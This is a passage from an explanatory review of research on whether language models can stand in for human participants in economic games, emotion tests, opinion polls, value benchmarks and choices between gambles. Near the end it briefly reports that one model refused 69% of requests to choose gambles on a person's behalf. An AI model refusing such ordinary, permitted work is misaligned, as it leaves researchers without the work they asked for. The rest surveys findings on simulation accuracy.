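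GPT-4 also failed to change its play in the last round or when the chance of further rounds varied. People adjust to both, so GPT-4 would probably miss some of the decline in cooperation seen in experiments with people. The comparison with people is otherwise fairly loose, because Akata and colleagues had their 195 human participants play against GPT-4 rather than the same scripted opponents. More participants took GPT-4 for a human when it predicted their moves before choosing its own, but this does not measure how well it predicts what a person would do.

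Other models play differently. *FAIRGAME* (2025) repeated the Battle of the Sexes with newer models. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the five small open models that Gao and Raffo tested mostly cooperated more than people do. With changing opponents, several cooperated more than 80% of the time, about three times the human rate.

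### A game the models had not read about

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses the 11-20 money request game, a simple game that is much less famous than the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

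Asking for 20 is the safe choice. If you expect the other player to do that, your best request is 19, which earns 39 shekels. If you expect 19, your best request is 18, and so on. Each step down takes one more level of reasoning about the other player, so a person's choice roughly measures how many steps they took. In the original experiment, the typical choice among 108 people was 17, three steps below 20.

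The researchers ran eight models from early 2024 a thousand times each. Most of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, nearly always chose 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's answers, by contrast, were more spread out than people's. All eight distributions differed from the human one by more than chance could explain.

In one variant of the game, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 a more attractive starting point. People chose 19 more often under this rule, but the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus stayed the same. In another variant, which removed most of the risk, people's answers hardly changed and the models' answers again stayed the same. The models matched people there, but perhaps only because they gave the same answers whatever the rules.

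Gao and colleagues then tried most of the usual remedies. Personas based on 143 real Americans did not make the answers more varied or more human. When given worked examples, the models copied them. Letting GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 consult the original research paper brought their answers closer to people's, but a clear difference remained. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the 108 human answers matched the human distribution, and that match is little evidence of how it would do on any other game. Centaur gave varied answers, but they did not fit the human pattern.

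These failures are surprising because models do well in the beauty contest, a famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning. Players typically pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Earlier studies found that models reason about as deeply as people in this game, or more deeply. When Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to recite the instructions for both games, the models recited those for the beauty contest correctly 75 to 100% of the time and those for the 11-20 game almost never.

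Textbooks and papers explain the beauty contest's rules, steps of reasoning and usual results, so contamination may be why models do better at it than at the 11-20 game, although the recitation test can't prove it. The games also differ in other ways, and some models clearly misread the 11-20 rules. The Claude 3 models sometimes explained that the bonus went to whoever asked for one shekel more. Cera Palatsi and colleagues noticed a similar problem with the prisoner's dilemma, where words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to apply standard game theory and ignore the payoffs they were given, so they used neutral words and labelled the choices A and B.

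### Why models and prompts disagree

Two influences seem to make models play games differently from people. One is training as an assistant, which favours generosity. When asked to explain its high requests in the 11-20 game, Claude 3 Opus cited fairness to the other player. Such explanations are weak evidence, however: GPT-4 cited a dislike of losses for its choice of 19, but still chose 19 when the rules fixed the losses. The other influence is a tendency towards the textbook solution, which grows with reasoning ability. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds models fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people across many types of game. In one ultimatum game study it includes, better reasoning moved the results away from human play and towards the theoretical solution.

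Which pressure is stronger depends on the model and the game, so no single correction, such as subtracting ten percentage points from the cooperation rate, would fix every simulation. The much stronger models of late 2026 may not play more like people. Their better reasoning should prevent them from misreading the rules, but it may also make them too calculating. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also notes a pattern in the literature of more capable models giving less varied answers.

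Prompts can change how a model bargains, so it is easy to find one that matches human behavior by accident. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of a model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. The model might match people perfectly when there is $20 to share, but the instruction makes no sense when there is $5. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" could work in both cases.

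For the 11-20 game, researchers gave copies of GPT-4o instructions to reason to different depths, then found the mixture of copies that best matched the original human answers. Mixtures based on historical figures or personality types could also fit one version of the game, but failed on others. The mixture based on reasoning depth predicted people's choices in four new variants with 53 to 73% less error than plain GPT-4o.

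A larger test used 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320, with 4,500 people playing one game each. In the average game, the mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o, which had no special instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium. This is strong evidence that a simulation can carry over to new games, because the researchers had fixed the mixture months before they created the games. The result covers variations on one kind of game, played for the first time. The two ratios also suggest that plain GPT-4o did slightly worse than the equilibrium.

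### Learning about people from simulated players

Simulated players can be useful even if they imitate people imperfectly. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, used them to train a separate, much smaller program that predicts human choices. In their game, a travel expert sees seven reviews of a hotel and shows one to the player, who decides whether to go. The player earns a point for going to a good hotel (one with an average score of at least 8 out of 10) or for staying home when the hotel isn't good. The expert gains whenever the player goes, so the player must learn over ten rounds how much to trust the reviews.

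The human data came from 210 people who played against six scripted experts. One expert always showed the best review, and another showed the best review of good hotels and the worst review of bad ones. The task was to predict each decision to go or stay by people whose games were not in the training data, though they played against the same six experts.

| Training data for the predictor | Correct predictions |
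|---|---|
| 110 people | just under 78% |
| 4,096 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B | 79.1% |
| 4,096 players simulated by Llama-3-8B | 71.9% |
| 4,096 players who judge only the current review | 76.6% |

People chose to go about 58% of the time, so always predicting "go" would be right about 58% of the time. Most of the improvement over that baseline comes from the review itself. Adding players simulated by Qwen raised accuracy by 2.5 points, apparently because they also reacted to how earlier advice had turned out. Predictions were more accurate when the simulated players used this history in a similar way to people, and less accurate when the model could see only the last round or two. Using players simulated by the small Llama model was worse than not simulating trust at all, but after further training on data from the 110 people, the same model's players raised accuracy to 80.1%.

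Qwen's simulated data beat the human data, but it took hundreds of simulated players to match 110 people. Accuracy also measures only whether a predictor favours the right choice. If people go 60% of the time in some situation, a predictor that puts the chance at 95% scores the same as one that puts it at 60%. The predictors trained only on simulated players gave less reliable probabilities than the one trained on people. That might not matter to a booking site guessing a customer's next choice, but it would matter if the site wanted to know how many customers will go. Adding the real players to the simulated ones largely fixed the problem, so the best use of simulation here was to supplement human data.

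### Strangers, small sums and short games

The people in these experiments had little at stake. The festival visitors played for lottery tickets, and Akata and colleagues paid a bonus of at most £2. Someone who cooperates when it costs a few pence may not cooperate when it costs a month's wages. Researchers can name any sum in a prompt, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues promised their models 10 euros a point. But checking whether the models' choices match people's would require data from people who had played for that much.

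The players were also mostly strangers who would never meet again. The hotel game included reputation, but only as a record of up to ten rounds with one scripted expert. None of the four basic games lets players gossip or choose their partners. Outside the games, people often choose whom to deal with, and a person who cheats a neighbour or a business partner may lose the trust of everyone who hears about it.

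The research also leaves out long relationships. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* criticizes earlier work on models for often using single or short games. Even a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can fit into one sitting, whereas two firms that share a project for a year have time to forget a grievance, replace the person who caused it or renegotiate the terms. Testing a simulation of such a partnership would require records of how real ones developed, including those that broke down.

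## Reported emotions and stated values

Researchers can record what each player does in a game, but when they ask people how they feel or what they value, they usually have only the answers. Such questions are cheap to ask and have decades of published results, so researchers often use them to test simulations. They are also the basis of synthetic polls, which are sold commercially.

### Recognising a feeling and reporting one

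Some emotion tests have questions with correct answers. For example, a test-taker might read about a woman whose colleague gets the promotion she wanted, then choose which of four words best describes her feelings. In 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five tests of emotional intelligence to six models. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people. A model simulating those people should also get about 56%, so 81% is a poor result for simulation.

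Other tests have no correct answers and compare the feelings a model reports with those people report. The best known is EmotionBench, which Huang, Lam and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 428 situations that psychologists have linked to eight negative emotions, such as anger, guilt and embarrassment. The model fills in a standard mood questionnaire, is asked to imagine being in one of the situations, and then fills in the questionnaire again. The questionnaire has ten words for positive moods and ten for negative ones, each rated from 1 to 5, so each total runs from 10 to 50. The researchers had 1,266 people do the same.

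The models' reported moods usually changed in the expected direction, but often by more or less than people's did, partly because the starting points differed. Before being given a situation to imagine, GPT-4 scored about 50 for positive mood, almost the maximum, and 10 for negative mood, the minimum. People averaged about 28 and 14. If an insult left both GPT-4 and an average person with a positive score of 20, GPT-4's score would have fallen by 30 points and the person's by 8. The model would match the person's final mood but greatly exaggerate the effect of the insult.

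The models under-reacted in another part of the test. After telling them to imagine one upsetting situation, Huang and colleagues asked how they would react to others that arouse the same emotion. The answers mostly stayed the same, and the researchers concluded that the models could not connect similar situations.

These models are now old, and the moods they reported at the start varied too much to support any general correction. Also in 2023, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on an anxiety questionnaire, whereas GPT-4 in EmotionBench reported no negative feelings. Newer models may well do better, but the high scores on tests with correct answers can't establish that, because a model may correctly answer that an insult makes people angry and still misestimate how angry the average person says they are.

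EmotionBench's human data are also limited because the participants only imagined the situations. People who imagine being insulted may report more or less anger than people who have just been insulted.

### What an induced emotion does to a choice

Emotions matter to a simulation mainly because they affect what people do. In 2024, Mozikov and colleagues tested whether emotions also affect models' choices. Their prompts assigned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 emotions such as anger before the models played four games, including the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-3.5's choices changed in ways that resembled human results, especially in the bargaining games. GPT-4 mostly kept to the choices it identified as rational, although anger sometimes disrupted this.

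People's choices change with their mood. In a 2007 experiment by Harlé and Sanfey, participants who had watched a sad film clip rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game than those who had watched a neutral one, even though their sadness had nothing to do with the offers. A simulation of sad participants that accepted unfair offers at the usual rate would miss this effect.

But telling a model that it is angry is a much blunter method than showing someone a film. The model has learned from text how angry characters behave, so when it turns down a low offer, it may just be playing one. A person in a laboratory has a mild mood and often doesn't know that the experimenter is interested in it. A fairer test would describe the film to the model without mentioning an emotion, then check whether its rejection rate changed by as much as people's. The test would also need a model whose baseline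 rejection rate for unfair offers is close to people's.

### Synthetic polls

Political surveys often also measure feelings. A feeling thermometer asks how warmly a person feels towards a group, such as Democrats or Muslims, from 0 to 100. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer such questions about 11 groups while playing various personas. Its average scores were close to those of the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, but the distribution of its answers differed. The same prompt also gave different results three months later.

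Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a broader test in 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) compared the answers of digital twins, each built from a respondent's profile, with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

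Exaggerated group differences are easy to miss because they can cancel out in the overall average. Suppose a town is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 90% of the Democrats and 20% of the Republicans support a new tax, so overall support is 55%. If a simulation shows 100% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans supporting it, overall support is still 55%, but the gap between the parties has grown from 70 points to 90.

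The review *AI-generated survey data* describes a similar result in an earlier study by Sun and colleagues (2024). Simulated Democrats voted for their party's candidate 99.96% of the time, and simulated Republicans 99.22%. Real partisans are usually loyal, but some defect. On sensitive topics such as race and religion, the model gave harmless answers whatever its persona. Beyond the choice of candidate, it reproduced the human results on only one of ten multiple-choice questions.

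The size of the error depends heavily on the model and the question. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris found average errors of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The test is one of several published by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. A 4-point error might be acceptable to a company that wants to know roughly how many people have heard of its brand, but a 23-point error could turn a clear majority into a minority.

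In a later test, the familiarity of the question mattered at least as much. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a simulation called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

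The good results are on questions that pollsters ask constantly, so contamination of the training data may explain them. Presidential approval also tends to change slowly, and repeating last month's figure would often get within two or three points of the current one. A synthetic poll would have to be more accurate than that to be worth paying for. It would be most useful for questions that nobody has asked yet, but THESEUS did much worse on those.

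Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help, and some of them made the answers worse. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error by almost nothing, from 6.8 points to 6.7. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if the 6.8 points had been random error, ten times as many respondents would have reduced it to about 2.2. Nearly all of the error must therefore come from systematic errors in how the model represents people's opinions, which adding simulated respondents cannot correct.

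Verasight has an obvious interest in these results, and Pew also polls people, but academic researchers who don't sell polls have reported similar findings. The under-dispersion that Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 resembles the near-universal opinions in Pew's test two years later, and Lam and colleagues found an extreme case in Singapore.

The human data can also be wrong. According to Pew Research Center's *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (2026), bogus respondents, including some AI bots, are getting into online polls that anyone can join. These respondents particularly distort estimates for young people and Hispanic adults. A researcher who tests a simulation against such a poll may partly be comparing one model's answers with another's, which could make the simulation look better than it is.

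### Which opinions a persona predicts

Personas can still predict some opinions fairly well. In the Taiwanese survey that Ku and colleagues used, accuracy depended on the topic. The researchers gave each model a person's answers to other questions, along with how the whole population had answered each question it had to predict. The table compares the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models, with that of the random forest trained on the same survey.

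| Question | Language models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67% | 66% |
| How well the government handled COVID-19 | 63% | 66% |
| Whether relations with China are improving | 59% | 71% |
| How the economy will do next year | 44% | 52% |
| How much they like one presidential candidate | 25% | 33% |
| Independence from or unification with China | 23% | 56% |

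Ku and colleagues attribute the order to how closely each opinion is tied to party support. Someone who supports the governing party will probably say that it handled the pandemic well and would improve welfare. Views on next year's economy depend more on personal judgement. The last two questions also have 11 possible answers, from 0 to 10, which makes an exact match harder.

The number of options can't explain the gap on independence, because the random forest faced the same scale and was right more than twice as often. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. If hedging means choosing the middle of the scale, that seems doubtful, because two of the three models gave answers that were more spread out than people's, by 12% and 24%. The models may instead have inferred too much from a person's other political views, much as GPT-4o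 did when it played a progressive or a conservative in the Moral Machine.

A standard statistical model given only five demographic facts about each person was right 47.0% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Most of the useful information was in people's answers to related questions. This suggests that silicon samples built only from facts such as age and education will predict poorly, at least on political questions like these, although a language model might get a little more out of such facts than the statistical model did.

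The same data suggest that under-dispersion isn't unique to language models. The language models' answers had between 32% and 46% of the human spread on whether it would be good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections, while the random forest's answers had only 20%. Any method that gives its best guess for each person will tend to choose common answers and leave out rare ones.

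### From what people say to what they do

Even a poll that measures opinions perfectly can fail to predict behaviour. Pew Research Center notes that surveys capture people's preferred candidate quite accurately but struggle to predict who will vote, largely because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour and tend to report what they hope to do. A language model that reproduces people's survey answers will also reproduce these wrong predictions.

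Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today, a vague psychological quantity, from the number of ballots cast for that candidate, which officials can count. Forecasting the count doesn't require talking to anyone, so there is nothing wrong in principle with using a model to do it if the forecast is accurate.

The 2026 US Senate elections provided such a test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with the results of 14 races. The synthetic polls' typical error on the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls published on the same day. An error of 8.3 points on the margin is about 4 points on each candidate's share of the vote. The difference of 1.9 points between synthetic and real polls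 could partly be luck, because 14 races are few and polling errors in different states often go in the same direction.

A simulation that reproduced the real polls exactly would still have missed the actual margins by 6.4 points, and comparing it with those polls would not have revealed the error.

Experiments can also change people's intentions more than their behaviour. In 2006, Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that changed what people intended to do, such as exercise more. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. Even if a model predicted the effect on intentions perfectly, its prediction would be more than 80% too high as an estimate of the effect on behaviour.

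Digital twins offer a more direct comparison because researchers can test the same twin on both answers and choices. Park and colleagues built theirs from two-hour interviews. Ku and colleagues report that these twins reached a normalised accuracy of 85% on a large American social survey. Normalised accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, for instance, a twin that is right 68% of the time scores 85%.

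*AI-generated survey data* found, however, that these twins predicted economic behaviour no better than simulations based only on a person's demographics or a short description of them. The two-hour interviews evidently helped the model a lot in predicting how people would answer a survey, but little in predicting how they would handle money. The twins' economic predictions may still have been useful, since the simpler simulations may have done reasonably well. But anyone who had seen only the survey results would have expected the interviews to improve the economic predictions too.

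Researchers can also ask the model to predict what a person would do instead of what she would say. For example, they can ask for the probability that a 25-year-old woman will vote, rather than prompting the model to answer as she would if asked whether she will vote. They can check the accuracy of that probability only against records of who voted.

### The values of the model itself

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested whether models choose actions that match their stated values. It combined 56 values, 12 countries and 11 topics such as health and politics. Each combination had one generated action that fits the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 in all. Models were asked how much they agreed with each value and, separately, which of the two actions they would choose. As often happens with people, the models' choices often failed to match their stated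 values, and the size of the mismatch varied a good deal between models and situations.

This gap between stated values and actions doesn't make models better simulators of people, even though people have one too. Suppose 80% of people say that saving water matters and 50% save it. If 50% of simulated people say it matters and 80% save it, the gap is the same size but in the opposite direction. That pattern is quite possible, since the models Cheung and colleagues tested were more altruistic than people whenever altruism required no action. The "actions" in Shen and colleagues' test were also answers to a question, with nothing at stake.

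The result is compatible with Li and Ji's finding that simulated people acted on their beliefs about the climate much more consistently than real people did, because the two studies measured different things. Shen and colleagues checked whether a model's own answers to separate questions agreed, while Li and Ji looked at whether simulated people with stronger beliefs also did more. A model could easily contradict itself across separate questions and still invent people whose actions match their beliefs too closely.

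*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring behaviour by testing models as agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over several steps. Each of the 4,335 tasks contains a conflict between two values that the instructions don't mention, and another model scores how well the agent's actions serve each value. When four models were given the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, their priorities differed strikingly between the two formats. For a simulation, this means that even a model's own answers are a poor guide to what it will do once it can act.

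The 14 models in the main test were also surprisingly alike. In a set of everyday values, privacy was among the two lowest priorities for all 14, and in a set of moral values, care or loyalty came first for 11. Using several companies' models might therefore add less variety to a silicon sample than one would hope, although the researchers didn't test the models with personas.

In a third set, benevolence was typically among the three lowest priorities. Schwartz and Bardi found in 2001 that people in different countries usually rate benevolence at or near the top of their values. The discrepancy might reflect a difference between models and people, or between acting on values and rating them. No people did the agent tasks, so the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

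The same limit applies to most recent benchmarks of values, which measure what the model itself prefers. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, written with the help of language models. In one, a dealer in highly toxic pesticides has three months before a ban. His father and the local farmers oppose safer methods, and other dealers threaten to boycott him if he promotes them. The model being tested writes in its own words what it would do and why. Two other models match its answer to four prepared options, which include compromising or giving up, and check how many of the reasons listed for those options the answer mentions. An answer that covers 9 of 12 reasons, for example, scores 75 out of 100 before any weighting of the options.

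GPT-5.1 had the highest score of the eight models tested. The score is meant to measure how well a model's values align with those of society, and a model can do well by giving thoughtful reasons for a responsible choice. To test whether a model can simulate pesticide dealers, researchers would need to know how many dealers changed their business before the ban and how many kept selling until the last day.

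## Choices between gambles

Many decisions are choices between a certain outcome and an uncertain one, such as a fixed salary or a commission, or an insurance premium or a small chance of a ruinous bill. Researchers call this risky choice, and they usually study it with gambles whose amounts and probabilities are all given. The benchmarks for morals, cooperation, emotions and values contain no such trade-off, so a model could match people on all of them and still badly mispredict who will buy insurance. In the Moral Machine, the respondent knows exactly who will die. In the prisoner's dilemma, the amounts are known but the odds depend on what another person decides. Questionnaires about moods and values don't involve amounts or odds.

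### Expected value and prospect theory

The simplest rule for choosing between gambles is to take the one with the highest expected value, which is the average payout over a very large number of plays. With outcomes x and probabilities p,

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between an 80% chance of 4,000 and 3,000 for certain. The gamble has the higher expected value (0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200), but about 80% of people took the sure 3,000. A simulation that always chose the option with the higher expected value would have a total variation distance of 0.8 from these people's choices, whereas one that chose between them at random with equal probability would have a distance of 0.3.

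Taking the 3,000 isn't necessarily a mistake, since the first 3,000 may be worth more to someone than the next 1,000. But researchers who study language models often call a choice rational only if it maximises expected value, so a model they describe as "too rational" follows that rule more closely than people do.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes people's choices with two functions. The value function turns an amount into its subjective value:

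v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

If σ is below 1, each extra pound adds less than the one before. If λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. The weighting function turns a probability into the weight it has in the decision:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated σ at 0.88, λ at 2.25 and, for gains, γ at 0.61. With these values an 80% chance has a weight of about 0.61 (the match with γ is a coincidence), and the two options are worth

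- gamble: 0.61 × 4,000^0.88 ≈ 900
- sure sum: 3,000^0.88 ≈ 1,150

The sure sum has the higher value because of the weighting function, and most people chose it. If people weighted the 80% correctly, the gamble would be worth about 1,180, slightly more than the sure sum, despite the curved value function.

A 5% chance, by contrast, has a weight of about 0.13, which helps to explain why people buy lottery tickets. The pattern reverses for losses, where people tend to avoid a small risk of a large loss but gamble when a loss is likely. A simulation that always chooses the safer option therefore can't reproduce human choices.

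The theory also needs a rule for how often people choose the better-valued option, because they don't all choose alike. A common one is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B)))

where U is an option's total weighted value and β measures decisiveness. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at very high β the better option wins every time.

### 9,831 gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared five models with people on choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 risky choice problems. In one problem, 71% of people preferred a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92 to a certain $27. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The comparison used only the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave participants feedback.

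The researchers asked the models to predict one participant's choice, to predict the percentage choosing each option, or to make the choice themselves. Each model either answered directly or first reasoned step by step. The table gives correlations for the first task. For comparison, people's choices correlated with expected value at 0.48.

| | With people, direct | With people, reasoning | With expected value, direct | With expected value, reasoning |
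|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

Reasoning made every model follow expected value much more closely, and far more closely than people do. The reported errors imply that most people chose the option with the lower expected value in about 26% of problems. When GPT-4o reasoned, it predicted the lower-value option in only about 3%.

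Reasoning also slightly raised the correlations with people. But it increased the squared error for three of the four models tested both with and without it, and the typical error was still about 40 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. One reason for the error is that the reasoned answers hardly varied. In a trial on 1,000 decisions, repeating the question always produced the same answer. Part of the error therefore comes from the model's answers varying less than people's, and this part would remain even if the model always picked the more popular option.

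The direct answers had a different problem, which is that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. Of the 18 theories of choice the researchers fitted to these answers, this one explained them best.

Changing the task made little difference. When GPT-4o chose for itself after reasoning, its choices correlated with expected value at 0.90, and giving the decision-maker a demographic profile didn't change the overall result. However, when asked to predict monkeys' choices, GPT-4o gave less rational answers that were closer to what people chose.

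### Working backwards from a choice

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models infer someone's preferences from their choices the way people do. They used a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues in which participants saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets. Each time, someone had picked a bundle containing a particular sweet, X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked X.

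The standard account is that people assume others choose sensibly but with some randomness. The probability of choosing bundle j is then

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where U is the total value of the sweets in a bundle. Bayes' rule turns this into an inference about preferences. Suppose sweets A and B are worth 1 each, and X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3. If someone picks X over A, the probability that X is worth 3 rises from 50% to 64%. If they give up both A and B for X, it rises to 73%.

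People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with this kind of account. The models compared the choices two at a time, and their rankings were also close to people's, with a correlation of 0.97 for GPT-4o when it reasoned. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was still 0.87.

Assuming that people are rational therefore works well for predicting how they interpret each other and badly for predicting how they gamble. This may also explain why simulated people seem convincing, since readers who expect others to be rational will find a rational simulated person believable. For the same reason, asking people whether simulated choices look human is a poor test of a simulation.

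Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices in choices13k, so it isn't clear that the models predicted them worse than people would have. Earlier research found that people also overestimate how close others are to being risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and its expected value.

### Newer models

These models date from 2024. Their successors mostly follow expected value even more closely, at least for simple gambles with stated odds.

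In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble, was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, but GPT-5.6's figure counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts went up one token at a time.

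The study had no human participants, but prospect theory gives a rough comparison. Its 1992 estimates put the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of 20 at about 7.5. GPT-4.1 almost exactly matched this estimate for a typical person, and its successors were further from it.

In another version, models chose for a person by estimating what that person would prefer, which is close to a simulation. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 switched at 7.76 and 7.98 tokens, near the rough human figure and well below where they switched when choosing for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models chose similarly for a person and for themselves, staying close to risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 69% of the requests to choose for a person, which makes it hard to use as a simulator.

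Several models became more cautious as the sums grew, as people do. Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Over the same range, GPT-5.6 Sol went from giving up roughly nothing to 8%. So even models that look perfectly risk-neutral in small gambles aren't risk-neutral everywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol was also strongly risk-averse when choosing investments for a teachers' pension fund. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found some risk aversion in all 12 models tested on a portfolio task, but their preferences shifted with the prompt.

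*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models and 360 Americans on the same gambles. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with expected value at 0.86 to 1. People's choices correlated with it at only 0.14, probably because the gambles were of a kind that leads people to depart from expected value. No leading model had a correlation above 0.42 with people, and the reasoning models were further from people than ordinary chatbots were. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of this difference. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the correlations could be quite different on others.

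Most of these tests measured the model's own choices. A current model may correctly predict that people prefer the sure 3,000 and still take the gamble itself. In 2024, models' predictions of people's choices were about as rational as the models' own choices, but that may no longer be true of every model.

### Fitting prospect theory to models

Researchers have also estimated prospect theory's parameters from models' choices. In Marks and Vollberg's *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models chose between sure sums and 50/50 gambles with gains and losses of up to £12. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure sum, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower.

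Estimates of λ for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 in the 1992 study of people. Without probability weighting, someone with a λ of 2.25 would need a possible win of at least £25 to accept a coin toss that could lose them £10, while someone with a λ of 1.59 would need at least £17.

The human value of λ is disputed, however. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites three meta-analyses that put it at 1.96, 1.31 and, for gambles with equal gains and losses, 1.07. If the lowest estimate is right, a model with almost no loss aversion may match people well.

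A model with a human-like loss-aversion coefficient (λ) may be reproducing published results. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstracts of meta-analyses of loss aversion and then offered them gambles. The models showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported more, even though the papers described it as a bias. Kahneman and Tversky's gambles appear in many textbooks, so a model that chooses a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 may likewise be reproducing its training data.

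The parameters can also mislead. In Ge and colleagues' main analysis, σ was 0.87 for both people and GPT-5.1, and γ was 0.79 for people and 0.81 for the model. GPT-5.1 simulated people less well than these close matches suggest, because its choices were almost always consistent, while people's choices between losses were close to random. Another version of the theory fitted the human data about equally well with σ at 0.04 and γ at 0.13, which would make people look very different from the model.

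Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found that prospect theory described the choices of two of their seven models poorly. They also told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. Gemini's parameter estimates were then moderately close to the human ones, but GPT-5 Mini's γ, which determines how probabilities are weighted, was 2.9, compared with about 0.7 for people. At those values, people treat a 10% chance as if it were about 17%, while GPT-5 Mini gives it almost no weight.

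Coin-toss gambles like those in the two newest studies can't reveal this kind of error, because people's most distinctive behaviour involves small probabilities. A model could match people's certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of 20 tokens and still wrongly refuse every lottery ticket.

### Described odds, experienced odds and real money

All the gambles above came with stated odds, so choosing between them was a decision from description. In a decision from experience, people learn the odds by seeing outcomes. Rare events tend to have too much influence on decisions from description and too little on decisions from experience. One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare events. If a jackpot comes up 5% of the time, ten draws will contain no jackpot about 60% of the time. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite studies that found the same reversal in language models.

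Ge and colleagues tested an intermediate case by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. This brought all the leading models closer to people, apparently for two different reasons. Ordinary chatbots moved sharply away from expected value. Reasoning models moved less, but people moved towards expected value, which brought them closer to those models. A simulation validated on stated odds may therefore have a different error when people learn the odds from a track record, as they do with restaurants or share prices.

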